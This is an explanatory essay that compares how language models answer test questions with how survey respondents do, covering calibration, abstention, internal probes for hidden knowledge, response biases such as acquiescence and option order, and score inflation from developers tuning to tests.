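Testers can ask for a number instead of relying on a model's wording. If the model is well calibrated, about 80 per cent of the answers it gives with 80 per cent confidence will be right. A common measure of calibration sorts answers into groups with similar confidence and averages the gaps:

calibration error = Σ (share of answers in group) × |average confidence − accuracy|

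Meng and colleagues found calibration errors of 0.42 to 0.57 for the five models in the table above. If these models were overconfident at every level of confidence, their average confidence ranged from 89 to 98 per cent, although they were right on only 34 to 54 per cent of the questions they answered. We can learn almost nothing from such high confidence about whether a particular wrong answer reflects a firm belief.

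A low calibration error can also be misleading. FLAN-T5-Base, an older model, had the lowest error of the nine, at 0.26, but that score apparently came from a default in the grading software. The software recorded a confidence of 50 per cent whenever a model didn't state one. FLAN-T5-Base was right on 24 per cent of the questions it answered, exactly 26 points below 50, which suggests that it never stated its confidence.

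Newer models show some signs of improvement. In Sadi and colleagues' study, Google's Gemma 4 31B hedged 39 per cent of its wrong answers, about twice the rate of the earlier Gemma 3 27B. This is an improvement only if it didn't also hedge its correct answers much more often. In Meng and colleagues' test, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3.5 9B had lower calibration errors than the older Qwen2.5 3B, but that model was also smaller, and the newest, Qwen3.5 9B, did worse than Qwen3 8B.

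Models have improved most clearly at deciding when to answer. On AA-Omniscience, Gemini 4 Carbon gave far fewer wrong answers than Gemini 3 Pro had a year earlier, without giving fewer correct ones, even though the questions had become harder. A model that abstained at random would lose correct answers at the same rate as wrong ones, so Carbon must be much better at identifying the answers it is likely to get wrong. That doesn't show that its stated percentages are accurate, since models don't always act on the confidence they state.

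### When to call an error a false belief

Before calling an error a false belief, a researcher needs to know how sure the respondent was, whether they would give the same answer again, and whether they had a real chance to say "don't know". The researcher should also apply these tests to correct answers to the same questions, to see how confident and stable real beliefs are by these measures.

An answer inferred from a clue in the question can pass these tests if the clue is there each time, so the researcher should also change the clues. In a survey, the researcher could remove a party's name from the question. With a model, the researcher should reword the question and also ask about an invented subject with similar details, sampling several answers with some randomness. A consistent error may also mean that the answer key is wrong, so the key should be checked.

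Few surveys or AI tests do all of this. Without it, researchers can calculate an error rate, but they don't know enough about why the answers were wrong to choose a remedy. If a model consistently repeats a falsehood from its training data, correcting the data may help. If it makes up a different answer each time, there may be no falsehood to correct, and the developer has to teach it the missing fact or train it to abstain.

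## How far a language model resembles a survey respondent

The lessons of survey research apply to language models only as far as a model resembles a person answering questions. The comparison assumes that the respondent has knowledge separate from the process of answering, that the way a question is asked affects people and models for the same reasons, and that the respondent is one person with motives. Researchers can test these assumptions more directly on models than on people, because they can examine and change a model's internal workings.

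### Is there a store of knowledge?

According to an influential view associated with the political scientist John Zaller, people rarely have a ready-made opinion to report in a survey. They put an answer together from whatever comes to mind when they hear the question. The opinions people gave about the fictitious Public Affairs Act fit this view. Answers about simple facts fit it less well, because someone who knows that John Roberts is chief justice knew it before the interviewer called, even if they take a moment to recall the name.

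A model's weights are fixed before a test begins, but they don't contain a readable list of facts. Researchers look for stored knowledge by training a probe, a small program that judges an answer from the model's hidden states (the numbers it computes while processing the text). In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) used probes on three small open models. They asked roughly 1,700 questions and sampled 1,000 answers to each. They then paired every right answer to a question with every wrong one, and measured knowledge as the share of pairs in which the right answer scored higher.

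One question was which company produces the Volvo B58. The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. The model, Gemma 2 9B, had to rank two right answers and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of a right answer and a wrong one.

| Source of the score | "Volvo Buses" | "BMW" | Pairs in the right order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of producing the answer | about 0 | 0.761 | 3 of 8 |
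| Probability of judging the answer true | 0.980 | 0.941 | 5 of 8 |
| Probe | 0.465 | 0.024 | 8 of 8 |

The probe's measure of knowledge was on average 40 per cent higher than the best measure based on the model's output. The gap was 57 per cent for Gemma but only 14 per cent for Llama. On about 7 per cent of the questions, the model gave no right answer in 1,000 attempts, yet the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one. Pressing a model for its best guess, as Sturgis, Allum and Smith did with people, would not bring out such an answer.

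The probe shows that the information is in the model, but not that the model uses it. Gekhman and colleagues also had to add the missing right answers to the list by hand. Adding wrong answers that the model is just as unlikely to give would help check whether the probe favours unusual answers. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) concludes that hidden states mainly show whether a model is drawing on stored knowledge, not whether its answer is true. A false answer that comes from the same recall process as a true one is therefore hard to detect.

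### How much of it is hidden?

Some of the knowledge that probes find is already visible in a model's output. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. Half of them did, and the model answered "yes" every time, so its accuracy was 50 per cent.

A probe separated the valid conclusions from the invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.96, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. But the model's own probabilities for "yes" and "no" achieved 0.89. "Yes" was always the more likely word, but its lead was usually bigger when the conclusion was valid. Villuri and colleagues corrected the answers by adjusting a single number, the cut-off between "yes" and "no", which raised accuracy to 81 per cent. Showing the model four worked examples had almost the same effect.

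In this case, a strong lean towards one answer explained most of the supposedly hidden knowledge. A shifted cut-off can't explain the gap that Gekhman and colleagues found, because they compared answers to the same question and used no cut-off. The two studies also used very different tasks, so the share of knowledge that only a probe can find may depend heavily on the task.

Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, looked for hidden knowledge in 16 open models without using a probe. They gave each model the first token of the right answer and let it continue. For answers longer than one token, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors.

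The first token of an answer is also a hint. Someone told that the host city of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" might guess Paris. Sok and colleagues therefore took questions where the right first token wasn't among the model's likely choices, and compared that token with a wrong one of the same kind to which the model had given about the same probability. If the right token were only a hint, the model should continue both with equal confidence. The four models they tested continued the right token more confidently 60 to 67 per cent of the time, where chance would give 50 per cent. The models therefore had some relevant knowledge, but part of the improvement probably came from the hint.

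People who have a word on the tip of their tongue are also more likely to recall it when they hear its first sound. Sok and colleagues call this a motivating analogy and don't claim that people and models share a mechanism.

### Changing the decision to answer

Other researchers have changed a model's internal states to see what makes it answer or abstain. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found one feature in Google's Gemma 2 models that is active when a name is familiar and another that is active when it isn't. When they strengthened the "unknown" feature in the smaller model, it declined to answer nearly every question, including one about a famous basketball player. When they strengthened the "known" feature, it made up facts about an invented player called Wilson Brown, though it declined only slightly fewer questions overall. The effects were weaker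 in larger models.

*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) reports a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) describes it in full. Claude declines to answer by default, and a feature for known names switches this default off. When the researchers activated "known answer" features, Claude said that Michael Batkin, whose name it didn't know, plays chess. Claude can make the same error without intervention if it recognises a name but knows nothing else about the person. This error resembles that of survey respondents who named Nancy Pelosi as the Senate minority leader, probably because they had heard of her.

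Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested whether confidence controls abstention. They turned SimpleQA questions into multiple-choice ones and measured GPT-4o's confidence when it had to choose an answer. They then let it abstain, and it did so on 57 per cent of the questions, mostly those where its confidence had been low. At a confidence of about 77 per cent, it was equally likely to answer or abstain.

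They then shifted the hidden states of another model, Gemma 3 27B, towards low or high confidence. The last column can be derived from the other two.

| Strongest push towards | Abstained | Right when answering | Right, as a share of all questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low confidence | 66.5% | 59.2% | 19.8% |
| High confidence | 7.0% | 53.7% | 49.9% |

When the model was pushed towards high confidence, the share of questions it answered rose by 59.5 percentage points and the share it got right rose by about 30 points. If it still got right the questions it had answered correctly before, about half of the additional answers were correct, twice the rate expected from blind guessing. The model had learned nothing between the two conditions, so its abstentions had hidden some knowledge, though some of the wrong options were easy to rule out, which may also have raised its score above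 chance.

The push may also have changed the model's inclination to answer, apart from any change in its confidence, because Kumaran and colleagues built it by contrasting questions where the model strongly preferred its answer to abstaining with questions where it only slightly did. They attribute about two-thirds of the effect to confidence and a quarter to a change in the rule for abstaining.

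Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, used a mix of answerable and unanswerable questions to search ten models for the parts that drive the decision to answer or abstain. A median of 5 per cent of the parts mattered. Those that promote answering tend to act early in the model's computation, and those that promote abstaining act later, often too weakly to reverse the decision. The table shows the effect of moderately amplifying each kind.

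| | Answered an unanswerable question | Abstained on an answerable one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unchanged | 29.6% | 32.0% |
| Parts that promote answering amplified | 41.8% | 21.0% |
| Parts that promote abstaining amplified | 19.7% | 41.5% |

Each change reduced one kind of mistake and increased the other, as we'd expect if it altered only willingness to answer. So models have something like the survey researcher's distinction between knowledge and willingness to answer, but the two aren't fully separate. Ferrando and colleagues' "unknown" feature weakened the parts of the model that retrieve facts about a name, so it affected recall as well as willingness to answer. When Nguyen and colleagues removed the parts that promote answering, the models became worse at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

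### Similar effects with different causes

Survey researchers have long known that people tend to agree with statements regardless of their content, a habit called acquiescence. One explanation is that people don't like to contradict whoever wrote the questionnaire. Qwen3-0.6B, which said "yes" 1,200 times, looks like an extreme case, although a shifted cut-off for answering "yes" accounts for most of its behaviour, and four examples were enough to correct it. Its overall accuracy of 50 per cent also hid the problem, because the model scored 100 per cent on valid conclusions and zero on invalid ones. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) avoids this by reporting the lower of the two figures.

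Other models lean towards "no". Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested models on 37,975 variations of questions about legal texts in English, German and Polish, with phrases such as "do you agree". In English, the models tended to answer "no". *Benchmarking LLM Competence* found that some models leaned strongly towards "yes" and others strongly towards "no". If models had simply picked up acquiescence from human writing, we'd expect most of them to lean towards "yes".

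Results for other response effects are just as mixed. According to the same paper's summary, *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (Tjuatja and colleagues, 2023) tested nine models on 2,578 pairs of questions and generally didn't find the human pattern. Models trained on human feedback reacted less to wording changes that bias people and more to changes that shouldn't matter. Braun points out that the study tested acquiescence with only 176 questions, all with phrases like "don't you agree", and that negative phrasing can itself affect people's answers.

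The order of answer options can affect a model more than it affects people. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) had Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, answer survey questions as members of different social groups, and reversed the order of the options half the time. The average answer moved by about 0.20 on a normalised scale, towards whichever options came last. People also tend to favour later options in some surveys, but usually only modestly. People who hear the options read aloud may choose the last one because it is the easiest to remember, whereas a model has the whole list in its input. The effect appeared in every group the model imitated, so it probably came from the model rather than the groups.

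Labels can matter as much as order. Villuri and colleagues varied the phrasing, order and labels of the two answers across five models. When the labels were meaningful words, accuracy depended mostly on how far the cut-off had shifted, and the models' ability to rank valid conclusions above invalid ones changed much less. When the labels were arbitrary symbols, some models' preferences reversed, which moving the cut-off can't correct.

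Rewording a factual question seems to matter less. Calderon and colleagues asked each of their questions in words close to the original Wikipedia text and again in more natural language. They found no significant difference in any of 104 comparisons. Most of the distortion in models' answers seems to come from the instructions and the answer format.

When a model shows a familiar survey effect, a tester should remove the supposed human cause and see whether the effect remains. If a model still favours the last option when the whole list is in view, it isn't doing so because it forgot the earlier ones, and a remedy designed to help people remember them probably won't work.

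### A respondent without fatigue or memory

A survey respondent gets tired, learns from earlier questions and may resent being asked the same thing twice. A model has none of these problems if each question starts a new conversation, so researchers can collect many replies. Calderon and colleagues collected about 4.5 million from 13 models, and Gekhman and colleagues found in 1,000 attempts that some right answers almost never appear.

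Unlike replies from 1,000 people, 1,000 replies from one model give a precise picture of that model's probabilities and no information about any other model. When several questions are asked in one conversation, the earlier questions and answers can also affect later answers, as they can in an interview. Given four worked examples, Qwen3-0.6B went from always answering "yes" to answering correctly 82 per cent of the time.

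Testers can also try as many instructions as they like and choose the one that works best. When Kumaran and colleagues' instruction to abstain below a stated confidence barely affected Gemma 3 27B, they had another model write 20 paraphrases. They used one that made Gemma abstain on every question when the threshold was 100 per cent. Seven of the 20 made it abstain on no more than 80 per cent of questions. Choosing the best wording shows that a model can follow such a rule, but it exaggerates how well the model follows the rule in general. A pollster who tried 20 wordings and published one would mislead readers in the same way unless they disclosed the selection, as Kumaran and colleagues did.

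A person may also want to seem well informed, support a party or finish quickly. Training can give a model similar habits, whether or not it has such motives. Ferrando and colleagues cite Google's technical report on Gemma 2, which says that training data encouraging refusals improved the model's scores on factuality tests. Kalai and colleagues argue that ordinary accuracy tests instead push developers towards models that guess. How readily a model answers therefore depends partly on which scores its developer wanted to improve. The closest human parallel is the Mechanical Turk workers whose earlier jobs had taught them to avoid errors.

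### Optimising against the score

Few people prepare for a survey about politics, but developers work hard to raise their models' test scores. Even choosing the highest-scoring of several finished versions can inflate a score. Suppose a developer tries 20 versions of a model on a 1,000-question test, and each version has a 50 per cent chance of answering any question correctly. Luck alone will typically move a score by about 1.6 percentage points. The best of the 20 should score about 53 per cent on the test but only about 50 per cent on new questions. Versions of a real model tend to make the same mistakes, so the inflation would usually be smaller.

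New questions can be used to detect this kind of inflation and memorisation of the old questions, but not whether developers have tuned a model to the scoring rule, because a model trained to guess will gain as much on private questions as on public ones. The close match between the public and private parts of AA-Omniscience therefore doesn't rule out such tuning. A tester has to change the rule to detect it, for example by scoring the same replies with and without a penalty for errors.

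Short tests are especially vulnerable to developers training models on the questions. Fei and colleagues found that 41 well-chosen questions could reproduce most of the ranking they got from 31,554. Using only those 41 saves a lot of money, but they no longer represent the rest once developers train on them. Delli Carpini and Keeter's five questions have the same weakness in principle, but few voters would study the answers to do well in a survey.

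### Does human test theory transfer?

Fei and colleagues' results are also some of the best evidence that methods designed for people work on language models. They used their data to predict whether a language model would answer a question correctly. A standard three-parameter item response model, the kind Lizotte and Sidman used to study the gender gap, was right in 82.3 per cent of cases. Fei and colleagues' own statistical model was right in 84.0 per cent, so the terms they designed for language models improved predictions only slightly.

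They still thought those terms were necessary, because a statistical model without them may, for example, count a preference for certain positions as a difference in ability.

*Large language models and surveys*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, raises a doubt about using survey questions to find out what values and political opinions models express. It describes survey data as valuable for testing how well models predict facts about people, but warns that systematic biases in models' replies can distort research into their views. This objection is stronger for opinions than for facts, because a factual test has an answer key. If a model's stated opinion changes with the order of the options, there may be no right answer to compare it with.

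But a test can have an answer key and predict other test answers well without being valid. Delli Carpini and Keeter used their discussion groups as an outside check. Fei and colleagues' estimates of ability have a correlation of 0.92 with a ranking based on users' votes, but users may vote for a reply because it is clear or friendly. A closer equivalent of the discussion groups would be to count the false statements a model makes in ordinary conversations and check whether its test score predicts the number.

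The sample is also a problem. Test designers usually estimate a question's difficulty from many people who learned separately, but Fei and colleagues' 189 models came from only 64 families, and models in the same family often share training data and design. The resulting difficulty estimates may not hold for a model trained in a new way. Human test theory is a good starting point, but its results need rechecking for each new generation of models.

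### Arithmetic and psychology

Many lessons from surveys rest partly on arithmetic and partly on how respondents behave. The arithmetic applies to any respondent, including a language model.

| Subject | True of any respondent | Depends on the respondent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Guessing | A blind choice among four options is right a quarter of the time | Whether wrong answers are blind choices |
| Abstaining | If abstentions and errors both score zero, guessing can't lower the score | Whether abstentions hide knowledge |
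| Penalties | With a penalty of 3 points, answering pays only above 75 per cent confidence | Whether the respondent stops answering below that |
| More options | A blind guess is less likely to succeed | Whether a longer list leads to careless choices |
| Choice of questions | Harder questions lower the average score | Which questions are hard |

The correction for guessing therefore has the same weakness for models as for people. A given penalty also sets the same confidence threshold for both, but the models tested so far have often responded weakly to it.

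Findings that depend mainly on human psychology shouldn't be applied to language models without new experiments. These include Luskin and Bullock's finding that a neutral introduction works as well as one that discourages "don't know" responses, and Jessee's that a "don't know" response indicates less knowledge than a wrong answer. Jessee's finding could easily fail for models, because a developer can train a knowledgeable model to abstain often and leave a less knowledgeable one to guess.
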